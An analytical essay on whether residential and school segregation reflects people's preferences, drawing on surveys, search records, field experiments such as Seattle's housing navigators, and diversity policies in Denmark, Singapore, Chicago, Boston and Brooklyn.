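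In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they may turn out to want, instead of trying to identify their true preferences. People whose wishes change with the setting can still value having more options, and can regard each choice as their own without explaining how it fits with the last. The proposal resembles his work on rights as permitted actions, which also leaves preferences out.

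By this standard, sorting a list does not reduce a manager's opportunity, because she can pick the same 1,820 combinations of four applicants from either the sorted or the unsorted list. But since the two lists give her equal opportunity, the standard is no reason to prefer the sorted one either. Sugden is also wary of planners who steer people towards results the planners favour. He thinks economists should address their advice to the people concerned, who can decide whether they want such help.

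Asking a manager to fill several posts together can change who holds authority as well as how the choice is presented. Someone who fills one post with three candidates has three options, while someone who fills five such posts can choose among 3⁵ = 243 teams. If a company used to let five managers fill one post each and now gives all five decisions to one of them, that manager gains much more choice and the other four lose theirs. This transfer of authority needs its own justification. If the same manager used to fill all five posts over a year and now fills them in one afternoon, she can still assemble any of the 243 teams, provided the candidates are willing to wait. That comes closer to a pure change of presentation. The last four of Luo and colleagues' experiments, in which the people choosing singly made their decisions at separate times, resemble this second case more closely.

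Defenders of deliberate diversity can cite these experiments as a good reply to step 1 of the override argument, because a pattern that depends on whether people pick one colleague or five, or on the headings in a list, cannot simply reflect what they prefer. Step 3 also fails where people had no settled preference to override. But the more diverse choice is not necessarily the authentic one, and an employer who claims to reveal managers' true preferences needs more evidence than a change in their choices. Where managers have a firm preference, such as the participants' preference for younger candidates, these methods do not change it and achieve little.

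An employer could get better evidence by showing managers both lists, explaining what the sorting does and letting them choose which to use. Managers who chose the sorted list would have endorsed the influence as well as the result. If the sorted list were the default, keeping it would be weaker evidence, because many people never change a default.

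## Surveys, search records and field experiments on stated preferences

People looking for a home search for months without seeing every vacancy, whereas someone hiring a colleague in an online experiment sees every candidate and chooses within minutes. Relatives, estate agents, landlords and a family's own habits all affect which homes it considers. Step 1 of the override argument is that a city's residential pattern simply reflects what people prefer. If so, what people say they want, where they look and where they live should roughly agree. Researchers have compared all three, and have also run field experiments that change how people search without ruling out any home.

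### Fifteen houses on a card

In the 1970s, the sociologist Reynolds Farley and his colleagues showed people in Detroit drawings of small neighbourhoods with different mixes of black and white households, and asked how they would feel about living in each. Clark and Fossett (2008) report in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* that black respondents generally liked an even mix best, while white respondents generally preferred a neighbourhood that was nearly all white. Later surveys in other cities found the same.

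The Detroit cards offered only two groups and a few fixed mixes. In 2000 the sociologist Camille Zubrinsky Charles instead gave people a blank card showing 15 houses, with their own in the middle, and had them fill in the other 14 with whichever groups they liked. People of every group drew fairly mixed neighbourhoods but gave their own group more houses than any other, a tendency that was strongest among whites.

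Neither kind of card measures preference cleanly. People may describe a more mixed neighbourhood than they want in order to seem tolerant, and earlier research suggests that whites do this more than blacks. People may also treat race as a sign of something else, such as crime or poor schools. To check this, researchers have described imaginary neighbourhoods, varying the racial mix separately from those other features. Concern about crime, poverty or schools explained part of the apparent racial preference, but race still had an effect of its own.

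The cards also leave out rent and commuting, so a woman who draws a mixed street and then moves to a less mixed one near her job may still have answered honestly.

### Where people look and where they end up

In the Chicago Area Study of 2004–05, interviewers gave people in Cook County a blank card of this kind, showed them maps of 41 communities in and around Chicago, and asked where they had looked for a home in the past ten years. Havekes, Bader and Krysan (2016), in *Realizing Racial and Ethnic Neighborhood Preferences*, compared 382 people's answers with census figures for the places where they had searched and the places where they lived.

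| Average share of the respondent's own group | White respondents | Black respondents | Latino respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the ideal neighbourhood | 46.5% | 36.8% | 31.7% |
| Where they had searched | 67.6% | 40.3% | 32.3% |
| Where they lived | 73.5% | 66.2% | 50.8% |

Most people in every group lived among more of their own group than they said they wanted, but the gap arose at different stages for different groups. Whites mostly departed from their stated ideal when they chose where to look. About half had searched in places where the white share was more than 15 percentage points above their ideal. Blacks and Latinos tended to search in the kinds of places they had described but ended up living in other kinds. Sixty per cent of black respondents lived in a neighbourhood where the black share was more than 15 points higher than in the places they had searched.

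The comparison is rough. Interviewers asked about the ideal neighbourhood after people had searched and moved, so some respondents may have adjusted their ideal to fit what they found. A card showing 15 houses also represents a much smaller area than a suburb, and a mixed suburb can contain divided streets. But mixed communities were overrepresented among the 41, which should have made it easier for people to match their ideal.

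Maria Krysan, one of the three authors, and the sociologist Kyle Crowder explain such gaps by what they call "social structural sorting". They argue that people rarely compare all the neighbourhoods they could afford. They start with places they know from relatives, friends, work or earlier homes, and rule out most others without looking closely. Because their friends, their relatives and the people in the places they already know tend to belong to the same group, the search can reproduce segregation even if nobody is trying to avoid anyone. *Promoting Integrative Residential Choices* applies this account to the puzzle posed by survey answers taken at face value, and examines which policies could make the same search habits promote integration.

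The Chicago data fit this account but do not confirm it. Whites who knew more about white communities than about mixed ones had searched in places whiter than their ideal in 55 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for other whites. But this difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and people also learn about places by searching in them, so their searches may explain what they knew. Havekes and colleagues add that some whites may have overstated their wish for a mix.

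The reply based on heuristics tends to merge three different explanations. Suppose a couple would like a mixed suburb but never visits one. They may have heard good things about such a suburb but take a shortcut by searching only where their friends live, because comparing every area is tiring. They may not know that the suburb is mixed or that they could afford it, and this lack of information is the only one of the three problems that a leaflet would fix. Or other people may stand in their way, as when an agent leaves the suburb off their list or a landlord there refuses them.

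Records of where people searched cannot separate these explanations, because all three would leave the same areas unsearched. They can show at what stage the gap opens between the neighbourhoods people prefer and those they live in. Black respondents had already looked in areas close to their ideal, so a failure to consider those areas cannot explain where they ended up. Money may be part of the reason. Black households with incomes under $20,000 were more likely than those with over $80,000 to live in areas with more Black neighbours than the areas they had searched. Reported discrimination did not predict the gap, but buyers cannot report discrimination they don't know about, such as an agent not mentioning a home.

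### The case that preferences matter in their own right

The geographer William Clark had found a similar mismatch in an earlier study. Most black respondents preferred a mixed neighbourhood, but only 7 per cent of them lived in one. Clark nevertheless argues that preferences would keep cities divided even if every barrier were removed.

Clark and the sociologist Mark Fossett examined blank-card answers from Los Angeles, looking only at the eight houses next to the respondent's own. Three-quarters of Asian respondents, 72 per cent of whites, 66 per cent of Hispanics and 60 per cent of blacks wanted at least three of those eight neighbours to belong to their own group. Few people in any group wanted only neighbours from their own group. But no neighbourhood can give four groups a near-majority each, and Clark and Fossett conclude that no mix would satisfy all of them.

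They also point out that a taste for an even mix can itself produce a divided city. Suppose a city has 200 black households and 800 white ones, and every black household gets a place in a half-black, half-white neighbourhood. Those neighbourhoods contain all the black households but only 200 of the white ones, a quarter of the total. The other 600 white households live entirely among themselves. The dissimilarity index, which adds up the gaps between the two groups' shares and halves the result, is then

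½ × (|1 − 0.25| + |0 − 0.75|) = 0.75,

which is high. Every black household in this city has the mixed neighbourhood it wanted. The index is high because it compares each neighbourhood with the city as a whole, so whether this counts as a failure depends on which kind of mix one is after.

Clark and Fossett then ran a simulation with three groups of almost equal size. Households cared equally about the quality of their housing, the average income of the 40 or so homes around them and the share of their own group there. When they wanted 20 per cent of their neighbours to be like them, the city stayed fairly mixed. When they wanted 40 per cent, it quickly became highly segregated, because in an even mix each group makes up only about a third of the neighbours. Raising the target further made little difference. The results were similar when households' targets varied around the average, as they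 did in the survey.

This is a strong argument against expecting the removal of barriers to be enough, but it gives much less support to step 1. Clark and Fossett observe that the simulated neighbourhoods were more segregated than most households would find ideal. They agree with the defenders of deliberate diversity that segregation goes further than people want, but disagree about what causes it.

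They also argue that the origin of a preference does not matter for their purposes, since households with the same target produce the same pattern whatever their reasons, but it matters a good deal for the override argument. One origin they list is the expectation that other groups will be unwelcoming or hostile. A black family that wants half its neighbours to be black for that reason might be content with fewer if the hostility went away, and an official who reduced the hostility would not be overriding the family's preference.

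Vybornova and Verma (2025) make a broader criticism in *You Don't Have to Live Next to Me*, writing that in Schelling's model "systemic injustice is disguised as individual choice". They recall a lecture at which a student asked whether people could use the model to play down systemic racism, and the lecturer replied that it is simple and it works. They also point out that American officials in the twentieth century cited residents' preferences to justify segregation in zoning, lending and the siting of public housing. That parallel does not show that anything in the model is wrong, and they acknowledge Schelling's own caveats. But their warning about how people use the model is fair, and the model cannot show how much of the division in Chicago or Los Angeles comes from preferences.

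Economists have tried to infer people's preferences from where they live. Aliprantis, Carroll and Young (2019), in *What Explains Neighborhood Sorting by Income and Race?*, found that preferences that differ by race can explain why high-income black households live in neighbourhoods similar to those of low-income white households, and that differences in wealth cannot. Davis, Gregory and Hartley (2023), in *Preferences over the Racial Composition of Neighborhoods*, used data from 197 metropolitan areas to estimate how a neighbourhood's racial mix affects households' decisions to live there.

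Ruling out wealth removes the simplest rival explanation, but an address shows only where the search ended. The addresses could look much the same if agents had steered black buyers towards black neighbourhoods, or if buyers had expected trouble elsewhere. Finding out whether this happens requires observing the search itself.

### What estate agents show

In a paired test, two people who differ in race pretend to look for the same home. The US housing department's 2012 study sent such pairs to estate agents and landlords in 28 metropolitan areas. The two testers were assigned the same income and other characteristics, and both asked about the same advertised property. They recorded what the agent or landlord told them and which other homes the agent recommended. The testers were not really looking for a home, so differences in taste cannot explain why an agent showed them different homes.

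Christensen and Timmins (2022), in *Sorting or Steering*, matched the recommended homes with neighbourhood data and reported strong evidence that discrimination limits where minority buyers can choose to live. In their main results, agents recommended homes in different places to minority and white testers, but did not reliably recommend fewer homes to minority testers. The share of high-income white households was about 2.7 percentage points lower in the neighbourhoods recommended to minority testers than in those recommended to their white partners.

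Chen, Gangji and colleagues (2024) later found two mistakes in the analysis, which they reported in a comment titled *The Many Misspellings of Albuquerque*. The testers had typed in city names by hand, and the statistical model treated every spelling as a separate city. Cleaning the names reduced the number of cities from 1,757 to 1,074. The analysis had also grouped testers recorded as being of "other" races with white testers. After both corrections, the gap shrank from 2.7 points to 1.0 and was no longer statistically significant.

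Other results changed in both directions. Among testers posing as mothers, the difference in nearby primary schools' test scores was no longer statistically significant for black testers but remained significant for Hispanic ones. Chen and colleagues still endorse the general finding of discrimination, though with effects that are usually smaller than the original ones. In *Response to "The Many Misspellings of Albuquerque"*, Christensen and Timmins thank them for a careful re-analysis.

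On this evidence, agents shape the options that buyers see, but how much is unclear. Paired tests are the best of these methods for identifying barriers that other people have set, because the searchers' own knowledge and habits do not affect the results. For the same reason, paired tests cannot show what a real family would have done about the missing listings. It might have ignored them or found them online.

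This doesn't refute Clark's argument, since he never denied that discrimination exists. But it makes it harder to treat current residential patterns as the result of free choices that officials should leave alone. Stopping an agent from steering gives a buyer more homes to choose from without removing any.

### Telling parents about schools

A lack of information is the easiest of the three explanations to test, because researchers can supply the information and see what changes. Justine Hastings and Jeffrey Weinstein did this in two experiments, published in 2008, in the public school choice plan of Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina. Lower-income families who received a list of schools' test scores were more likely to choose higher-scoring schools than families without the list, and the effect was greater where there was a high-scoring school nearby.

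All the families could already have applied to those schools. Unlike the sorted lists of job candidates in the laboratory, the test scores gave people relevant information, which makes it easier to regard the new choice as a better expression of what they wanted. But the design cannot distinguish parents who did not know the scores from parents who could have looked them up but had been relying on a shortcut, because a short printed list helps both groups.

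A later trial applied the idea to housing. Peter Bergman, Eric Chan and Adam Kapor worked with a rental website that many low-income tenants use, and showed some of its users the quality of the schools for each listing. These families moved to areas where schools scored 0.1 standard deviations higher on state tests. The improvement was real but small, and it cost very little. In Chicago, another team offered tenants $500 and optional advice if they moved to a better-off area, and found no effect.

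None of these trials was designed to produce a mix. A parent who picks a school for its test scores may make it more or less mixed, depending on who the parent is and who is already there.

### Housing navigators in Seattle

The most informative field experiment studied families in the Seattle area who received housing vouchers, a government subsidy that pays much of the rent on a private home. The vouchers were worth $1,540 a month on average, and families could use them in many neighbourhoods with good prospects for children, but few did. *Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Bergman, Chetty and colleagues, 2024) examined whether these families preferred other neighbourhoods or something was stopping them from moving to these ones.

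They defined a high-opportunity area as a census tract that ranked in roughly the top third locally for the later incomes of children from poor families. Between April 2018 and April 2019 they enrolled families with a child under 15 and randomly assigned each to one of two groups. The analysis covered 425 families. The control group attended the usual briefing on how to use a voucher. The other group also got help from a "navigator", who spent about six hours with each family. Navigators explained which areas were high-opportunity, helped people prepare applications and explain bad credit records, looked for suitable homes and talked to landlords. They could also pay fees and deposits, averaging about $1,060 per family.

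In the control group, 15.4 per cent of families moved to a high-opportunity area, compared with 53.2 per cent of families who had a navigator. About 87 per cent of families in each group found a home, so the help changed where they lived but not whether they found a place. The effect was at least 25 percentage points in all 36 subgroups the researchers examined.

More than half of the families with navigators moved to these areas, while more than four in five families in the control group lived elsewhere. Because the assignment was random, the two groups had the same preferences on average at the start, so many families' addresses did not reveal their preferences. An economist who saw only the control group's addresses might have concluded that most families preferred to live elsewhere. Bergman and colleagues note that models of neighbourhood choice that leave out barriers to search have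 implied, contrary to the experiment's result, that poorer families strongly prefer poorer areas.

A second trial, with 287 families, separated the parts of the help.

| Help offered | Initial cost per family | Share moving to a high-opportunity area |
|---|---|---|
| Usual briefing only | – | 12.5% |
| Information, and money for those who moved to such an area | $338 | 21.4% |
| The same, with limited help from a navigator | $634 | 26.3% |
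| Full help from a navigator | $2,692 | 53.3% |

The effect of information and money was too small to distinguish from chance, even though the families stood to gain about $1,090 by acting on the information. So neither a lack of information nor a lack of cash for the deposit can be the main explanation. In interviews, fewer than 3 per cent of the families described the programme as a way of learning that these areas existed, and many already knew about them. One mother had always heard that the schools in Bellevue, a suburb, were better than those in Seattle.

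Shortcuts are harder to separate from barriers, because navigators dealt with both. They took over much of the searching from parents who had little time and many other problems, and 73 per cent of the families who moved to a high-opportunity area in the first trial mentioned that the search had become simpler. Navigators also persuaded landlords to accept tenants they might have refused, and 47 per cent of these families rented a home that a navigator had referred them to. A couple in the group with limited help had searched for about five months and spent $300 to $500 on application fees without finding anyone who would take them, so their problem was not a failure to look. The trial did not assign some navigators only to families and others only to landlords, which could have shown how much each kind of help contributed.

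Before the first trial, some families said they did not feel good about moving to an opportunity area. With a navigator, 53.4 per cent of them moved to one, the same share as among families who had welcomed the idea. A critic could say the navigators persuaded these families to change their preferences, rather than helping them act on the ones they had. Bergman and colleagues think many families had doubted that any landlord in such an area would accept them, so their reluctance was partly pessimism about their chances.

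Later outcomes mostly support this reading. Three years later, 58.6 per cent of the families who had been offered a navigator and had used their vouchers lived in a high-opportunity area, compared with 22.4 per cent in the control group. In interviews with 130 families after they had moved, 64 per cent of those with navigators were very satisfied with their neighbourhood, against 46 per cent of the others. That difference is only borderline significant, and people may stay in a place because moving again is a nuisance. But if the families had preferred their old areas, more of them would probably have gone back.

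Families in the programme could use their vouchers anywhere in the housing authority's territory, although the extra help was available only for high-opportunity areas. In Moving to Opportunity, an earlier American experiment from the 1990s, families in the main treatment group had to move to a low-poverty area to use their vouchers.

The programme did have drawbacks for other people. Each flat rented to a family with a voucher was unavailable to another renter, probably one without a voucher. Taxpayers also paid more in rent subsidies, about $17,600 per family over seven years, because the families moved to more expensive areas. These are reasons to ask whether the programme is worthwhile, but neither overrode the preferences of the families who moved.

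### The mix in the new neighbourhoods

An area can be high-opportunity, low-poverty or mixed without being the other two. In the Seattle trial, families with navigators lived in neighbourhoods with an average poverty rate of 13.4 per cent, barely lower than the control group's 14.9 per cent. Median household income in their neighbourhoods was much higher, at about $79,900 compared with $67,000. Residents were also more often white (56 per cent against 49) and less often black (8 per cent against 11).

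About half of the families in the trial were black, and a black family that moves to a mostly white area makes it slightly more mixed. A quarter were white, and their moves to such areas may have had the opposite effect. The numbers were tiny either way, since the 118 families who moved to high-opportunity areas with a navigator's help spread out over 46 census tracts, an average of two to three families per tract.

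That is too few to test Clark's prediction. His argument is about what existing residents do when the mix around them changes noticeably, and two or three new families would hardly change it. If thousands followed, some residents might leave, as in his simulations, and the area might lose some of the qualities that attracted the newcomers. Bergman and colleagues similarly warn against assuming that the benefits to children would stay the same in a larger programme. The US government has since set up a trial of similar services in nine other cities, which should show whether navigators elsewhere can repeat the result. To learn how neighbours respond, researchers would have to help many families move into the same few areas and follow the people who already live there.

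## Diversity policies in operation

A family in the Seattle experiment could refuse a navigator's help and use its voucher wherever it liked. Other governments have tried to change the mix with rules that people cannot refuse. To judge such a rule against the override argument, we need to know which options it removed or gave to someone else, who bore the burden, how far the mix changed, and whether people left the system to avoid it. We have some of this information for housing rules in Denmark and Singapore and admissions rules in Chicago, Boston and Brooklyn. Denmark's rule is the most drastic of the five because it can force a family out of its home.

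### Denmark: ending leases

*Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin* (de Vries, 2025) lists three categories of troubled estate under Denmark's Law on Public Housing: vulnerable areas, parallel societies (formerly "ghettos") and transformation areas (formerly "hard ghettos"). In the last two, more than half the residents are immigrants from non-Western countries or their descendants. According to *Prohibition of discrimination* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), an estate counts as a transformation area if, among other conditions, that share has exceeded 50 per cent for the past five years. The other conditions concern matters such as employment, education and crime.

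The housing association that owns a transformation area must draw up a plan to reduce public family housing there to 40 per cent by 1 January 2030. The association may sell homes to private developers, demolish them or convert them into housing for young people (Justesen, 2025). In such cases it must end the residents' leases.

This law can force tenants out of their homes whatever their origin, even if they have a lease and want to stay, so step 3 of the override argument clearly holds here. Nozick's objection also applies, because each tenant had a lease and nobody had a title to the estate's mix of residents.

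It is harder to tell how far the mix changes, because an estate can leave the list without becoming more mixed. Suppose an estate has 1,000 residents, of whom 550 are in the non-Western category. The owner converts some flats and 100 people move out, 55 of them from that category. The share is still 55 per cent, but the estate no longer counts because the law's thresholds apply only to estates with at least 1,000 residents. Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør, fell below that limit after a conversion. MiGAZIN's *Dänemarks „Ghetto-Gesetz“* (2026) adds that a housing company report shows how the estate was supposed to escape a stricter classification.

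The effect on the city also depends on where the tenants go. If they move to a similar estate across town, their old estate may become more mixed while the city stays as divided as before. Their departure doesn't show what they prefer, since they had no choice.

Tenants from Ringparken in Slagelse and Mjølnerparken in Copenhagen challenged the plans for their estates. The High Court of Eastern Denmark asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the law was compatible with the directive against racial and ethnic discrimination (case C-417/23). On 18 December 2025 the EU court answered that such a law may discriminate both directly and indirectly, as the European Database of Asylum Law's *CJEU* reports. The EU court left the Danish court to apply that answer to the facts.

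Under the directive, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of their ethnic origin, and governments have almost no way to justify it. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage. A government can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.

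On 23 November 2026, Denmark's Supreme Court ruled in a separate case that seven households from Nøjsomhed had brought after receiving notice in 2020. According to the court's announcement, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (Højesteret, 2026), the "non-Western" criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination. A spokesperson for the tenants' campaign Almen Modstand said the court had failed in its task as the highest guarantor of legal rights (Larsen (2026), in *Almen Modstand*). The ruling settles a question of discrimination law, but tenants still lose their homes when the notice is lawful.

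### Singapore: limits on blocks and neighbourhoods

Singapore's housing history resembles Nozick's basketball example. The Housing and Development Board (HDB), which builds the flats where about 80 per cent of the population lives, used to allocate new flats so that every block reflected the country's ethnic mix. From 1971 it let owners resell. By the late 1980s, officials saw Chinese buyers concentrating in Ang Mo Kio and Malay buyers in Bedok and Tampines. Voluntary sales had upset the pattern, and since 1989 the government has checked every resale to maintain it.

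Singapore did not start from free choice, however. The British colonial town plan had assigned Malays, Chinese, Indians and Europeans to separate zones, according to a parliamentary answer from the Ministry of National Development (2021).

The Ethnic Integration Policy limits each group's share of the flats in every block and neighbourhood. A block has about 74 households on average and a neighbourhood about 4,000.

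| Group | Share of population, 2000 | Neighbourhood limit, 1989 | Block limit, 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 77% | 84% | 87% |
| Malay | 14% | 22% | 25% |
| Indian and other | 8% | 10% | 13% |

In 2010 the government raised the limits for Indians and other minorities to 12 and 15 per cent, according to SG101's *HDB Ethnic Integration Policy (1989)*.

When a block has reached its Chinese limit, a Chinese owner there can still sell to anyone, because the sale cannot raise the Chinese share. A Malay owner can sell to a Malay or Indian buyer but not to a Chinese one, and so loses access to the largest group of buyers. Chinese buyers also have fewer flats to choose from. The rule never evicts anyone, so blocks that were over a limit in 1989 could stay over it.

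A school can meet a ceiling on one group's share of seats by leaving other seats empty, but Singapore's ceilings on each ethnic group's share of flats work better because flats rarely stay empty for long. If Chinese households hold at most 87 per cent of a full block, other groups must hold at least 13 per cent.

### Who pays for Singapore's mix

In *Estimating Ethnic Preferences Using Ethnic Housing Quotas in Singapore*, the economist Maisy Wong (2012) measured how the quotas affected resale prices. She matched more than 500,000 names in the telephone directory to ethnic groups, calculated each block's ethnic mix, and compared prices in blocks just above and below the quota limits. Flats affected by the Chinese limit sold for about 5 to 8 per cent more than comparable flats. Those affected by the Malay limit sold for about 3 to 4 per cent less, and those affected by the Indian limit for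 about 3 per cent less.

If all groups would pay the same for a given flat, the limits would not affect prices, because an owner who lost one buyer could find another at the same price. The price differences therefore suggest that groups value the same places differently. Wong could not see who bought each flat, so she estimated buyers' ethnicity from people who had changed address between two editions of the directory.

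The average price is higher under the Chinese limit, but some owners are worse off. In a block at the limit, Chinese buyers can buy only from Chinese owners, who can charge them more, while minority owners have to find buyers from groups with lower average incomes. *Tracking Ethnic Integration Policy* (Leong, 2026) reports that minority owners in estates such as Bishan and Queenstown wait longer for a buyer and sometimes accept far less than the going price in their own block. Data on completed sales also leave out owners who gave up trying to sell, so *Estimating the distortionary effects of ethnic quotas in Singapore using housing transactions* (Wong, 2014) examined differences in the quantity of sales as well as in prices.

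The ministry acknowledged in 2021 that these owners may feel they are personally paying for a policy that benefits everyone. It added that the next buyer may gain from the lower price. That is true, but the buyer's gain does not compensate the seller, particularly one who bought before the block reached its limit. Judged by the preferences of the people involved, the policy is not a Pareto improvement over free resale.

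Owners can ask the HDB for more time to sell or for a waiver of the limit. Since March 2022, they have also been able to ask it to buy the flat. The Ministry of National Development's *More Support for Flat Owners Constrained by the Ethnic Integration Policy* (2022) sets out the usual conditions. The owner must have owned the flat for at least ten years and tried to sell it at a reasonable price, normally for six months. A licensed valuer assesses the flat, and the HDB makes an offer, which the owner has three months to accept. An owner who declines must wait a year before asking again.

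This moves part of the cost from the owner to the public, but the HDB has rarely done it. The Ministry of National Development (2024) gave these figures for 2023 and 2024 in an answer dated 13 November 2024:

| Owner's group | Appeals | Granted | Share granted | Granted through buyback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian and other | 383 | 137 | 36% | 6 |
| Malay | 173 | 48 | 28% | 2 |
| Chinese | 137 | 26 | 19% | 0 |

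More than half the appeals came from the smallest of the three groups. In 2020, appeals amounted to about 2 per cent of resale applications. This is a minimum estimate of how many owners the policy constrains, because those who accept a low offer or decide not to move never appeal. Leong notes that nobody has yet evaluated the effect of the buyback scheme.

Support for the policy seems broad. In a survey by REACH, the government's feedback unit, more than 60 per cent of Singaporeans agreed that housing quotas were an important way to promote integration, and fewer than 10 per cent disagreed. Support was similar across ethnic groups. However, agreeing with that statement does not show that respondents would be willing to lose money on their own flat.

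### What Singaporeans prefer, and whether the policy worked

Wong also used the limits to estimate what people want. When Chinese families move to a largely Chinese area, an economist normally cannot tell whether they want Chinese neighbours or something else there, such as a temple. The limits lead different groups to pay different prices for the same place, which helped Wong separate the two motives.

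She found that all three groups wanted some neighbours of their own group but, once that group reached a certain share of the neighbourhood, preferred new neighbours from other groups. That share was about 52 per cent for Chinese residents, 28 per cent for Malays and 12 per cent for Indians. The average neighbourhood was 79 per cent Chinese, 13 per cent Malay and 8 per cent Indian. The typical Chinese household would therefore have preferred fewer Chinese neighbours, while the typical Malay or Indian household would have preferred somewhat more neighbours of its own group.

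These estimates have wide margins of error. For Malays, the data are compatible with a preference that never turns down. The method also relies on price differences between groups, but Wong's estimate of how strongly price affects choices is not statistically significant. The result for Chinese households is firmer because she could reject any turning point above 59 per cent.

If that result is right, Chinese buyers had some reason other than wanting so many Chinese neighbours for filling neighbourhoods to the 84 per cent limit. Wong concludes that they probably wanted the local amenities. The resulting pattern reflects a preference for something other than the mix, which is enough to defeat step 1 as a claim about diversity. The ministry argued similarly in 2021 that individually reasonable wishes, such as living near one's parents, could "inadvertently" lead to segregation.

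A limit can still prevent a family from getting the flat it wants most. A Chinese household might be glad that the policy keeps its neighbourhood mixed but annoyed that the limit stops it from buying the Malay neighbour's flat for a grandmother.

Official figures on the mix are easy to misread. According to Leong, 24.4 per cent of blocks had reached at least one limit in 1989, 27.9 per cent in 2016 and 30.8 per cent in 2025. The ministry cited a similar figure in 2021 as evidence that concentrations would grow without the policy, but a critic could cite the increase as evidence that it has failed.

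Neither conclusion follows from the count alone. A block that falls from 95 to 88 per cent Chinese remains over the limit, and one that rises from 80 to 87 per cent is added to the count. If both happened, the count would rise although the two blocks together had become slightly less concentrated. The limits for Indians and others also changed in 2010, and the number of blocks grew from 4,825 in 1989 to 8,250 in 2016. The figures do show that many blocks would probably exceed the limits if nothing prevented it.

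Wong gives figures for three towns before and after the policy. In 1988 the Malay share in Bedok and the Indian share in Yishun were almost three and a half times the levels that would have maximised total satisfaction in her model. By 1998 they were within two and four percentage points of those levels, respectively. The Chinese share in Redhill hardly changed. Wong warns that such extreme towns would probably have moved towards the average anyway, so the improvement is an upper limit on what the policy achieved.

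In 2005, only about a third of neighbourhoods across the country were within one standard deviation of the model's best allocation. Some neighbourhoods would exceed the limits in that allocation, because people differ in which local amenities they value. A uniform limit can therefore block some moves that would raise total satisfaction. However, the calculation assumes that schools and other amenities would stay the same when the residents changed.

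Anyone who can afford private housing can avoid the limits, so, as in New York, the rich can opt out most easily. Wong points out that people who most want to live among their own group may have chosen private housing, which would make the remaining public-housing residents look more open to a mix than Singaporeans as a whole.

### Chicago: neighbourhood in place of race

An admissions rule can change which pupils get seats in future, but it cannot remove those already enrolled. Chicago's selective high schools considered applicants' race until 2009, when a federal court ended the city's desegregation decree. The city then switched to a rule based on where applicants live, dividing census tracts into four tiers by measures such as income and education. Schools filled 30 per cent of their seats with the highest-scoring applicants from any tier. They split the other 70 per cent equally between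 the tiers and admitted the highest scorers in each.

In *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action* (2021), Glenn Ellison and Parag Pathak compared the neighbourhood rule with one that considers race directly. Any rule that departs from admission by score alone lowers the average score of the students admitted. They found that, at the two most competitive schools, 24 and 20 per cent of the reduction under the neighbourhood rule was necessary to reach the same minority share. If the neighbourhood rule lowered the average by ten points, a rule that considered race directly could have achieved the same share with a fall of about two.

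The neighbourhood rule is less precise because a poor tract has some well-off residents. Within each tier, seats go to the highest scorers, who are often the most advantaged children in it. Ellison and Pathak found that the rule was less effective than racial quotas at admitting low-income students, although it was based on economic disadvantage.

Under either rule, some applicants who would have got in by score alone lose their places to others, but neither rule changes what a family may list. The lost points measure how much less selective the schools became. They do not measure how much the displaced families minded or how much the admitted families gained.

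Many opponents of racial quotas object more to officials using race at all than to the number of places reallocated. They may prefer the neighbourhood rule even if it lowers scores four or five times as much. But a rule based on addresses also gives parents a new reason to choose a particular address. A family just inside a richer tract could improve its child's chances by moving a few streets.

### Boston: a reserve that did almost nothing

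From 1999, Boston reserved half the seats at each school for children who lived within walking distance, as a compromise between supporters of neighbourhood schools and supporters of wider choice. Umut Dur, Scott Kominers, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez showed in *Reserve Design* (2018) that the order in which the city filled the seats cancelled most of the reservation's intended effect.

Suppose a school has 100 seats, half of them reserved, and 200 applicants. Half the applicants are local, and every applicant has a random lottery number.

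| Rule | Local children admitted | Other children admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 50 | 50 |
| Reserved seats filled first | 50 | 50 |
| Open seats filled first | 75 | 25 |

If the school fills the reserved seats first, those seats go to the 50 local children with the best numbers, most of whom would have got in without a reserve. The remaining local children all have numbers in the worse half, so the open seats go to the 50 children from elsewhere with the best numbers. If the school fills the open seats first, about 25 go to local children, and another 50 local children then take the reserved seats. These figures are averages.

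Boston filled the seats reserved for local children before the others. As a result, the reserve gave local families little in practice, and children from further away kept most of the access they would have had without it. Once this became clear, the city abolished the reserve instead of reversing the order.

An observer who compared enrolment with and without the reserve might have concluded from accurate data that local families did not much want their local schools. That conclusion would have been wrong, because a detail of the procedure caused the enrolment pattern.

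An effective reserve of places for local children also has drawbacks. Che and colleagues describe a city with two districts, each with one school, where families' taste for a district is unrelated to their taste for its school. If children must attend the school where they live, the half of families who prefer one district but the other district's school have to give up one or the other. Open enrolment removes this conflict as long as both schools have room, but priority for local children brings part of it back. Neighbourhood assignment therefore constrains choice too, so it is not a neutral baseline from which diversity policies depart.

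### Brooklyn's District 15: lotteries in place of screens

Middle schools in District 15 used to set their own entry requirements, and some demanded high test scores and good behaviour reports. The Washington Post, quoted in Education Next, reported that incoming classes at the favoured schools became whiter and wealthier each year. For classes entering from autumn 2019, the district replaced these requirements with a lottery. It gave priority for 52 per cent of seats to pupils who came from low-income families, were learning English or lived in temporary housing.

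Families could still rank the schools as they liked, but priority for the popular schools shifted from pupils with high marks to pupils in the priority groups. This constraint is mild compared with those in Denmark or Singapore, because nobody lost a home or had trouble selling one.

The target was for priority pupils to make up between 40 and 75 per cent of each school, and eight of the eleven schools met it in the first year. Officials told the city council that the total number of white pupils in the district had remained stable.

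Finn wrote that the new system assigned 45 children to Charles O. Dewey, a mostly Hispanic middle school with low ratings, and that most never arrived. The priority groups' share of the school's sixth grade fell only from 95 to 92 per cent. Finn saw "early signs of middle-class exit" and inferred that the missing children had gone to charter or private schools or left the district.

Both accounts may be right, since one covers the district and the other a single school. A stable number of white pupils makes a large white exodus in the first year unlikely, but families of other groups may still have left, and white newcomers may have replaced white pupils who left. The missing children at Dewey are good evidence that a lottery cannot fill a school that families are determined to avoid. To show that the plan caused them to leave, one would need to know how many assigned pupils did not arrive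 at Dewey in earlier years, and where the missing children went.

Even if the families left because of the plan, their motive is uncertain. Finn allows that some parents may object to their children's classmates, but thinks it at least as likely that they object to the school's quality. If quality is the reason, improving Dewey could bring families back without any change to the lottery.

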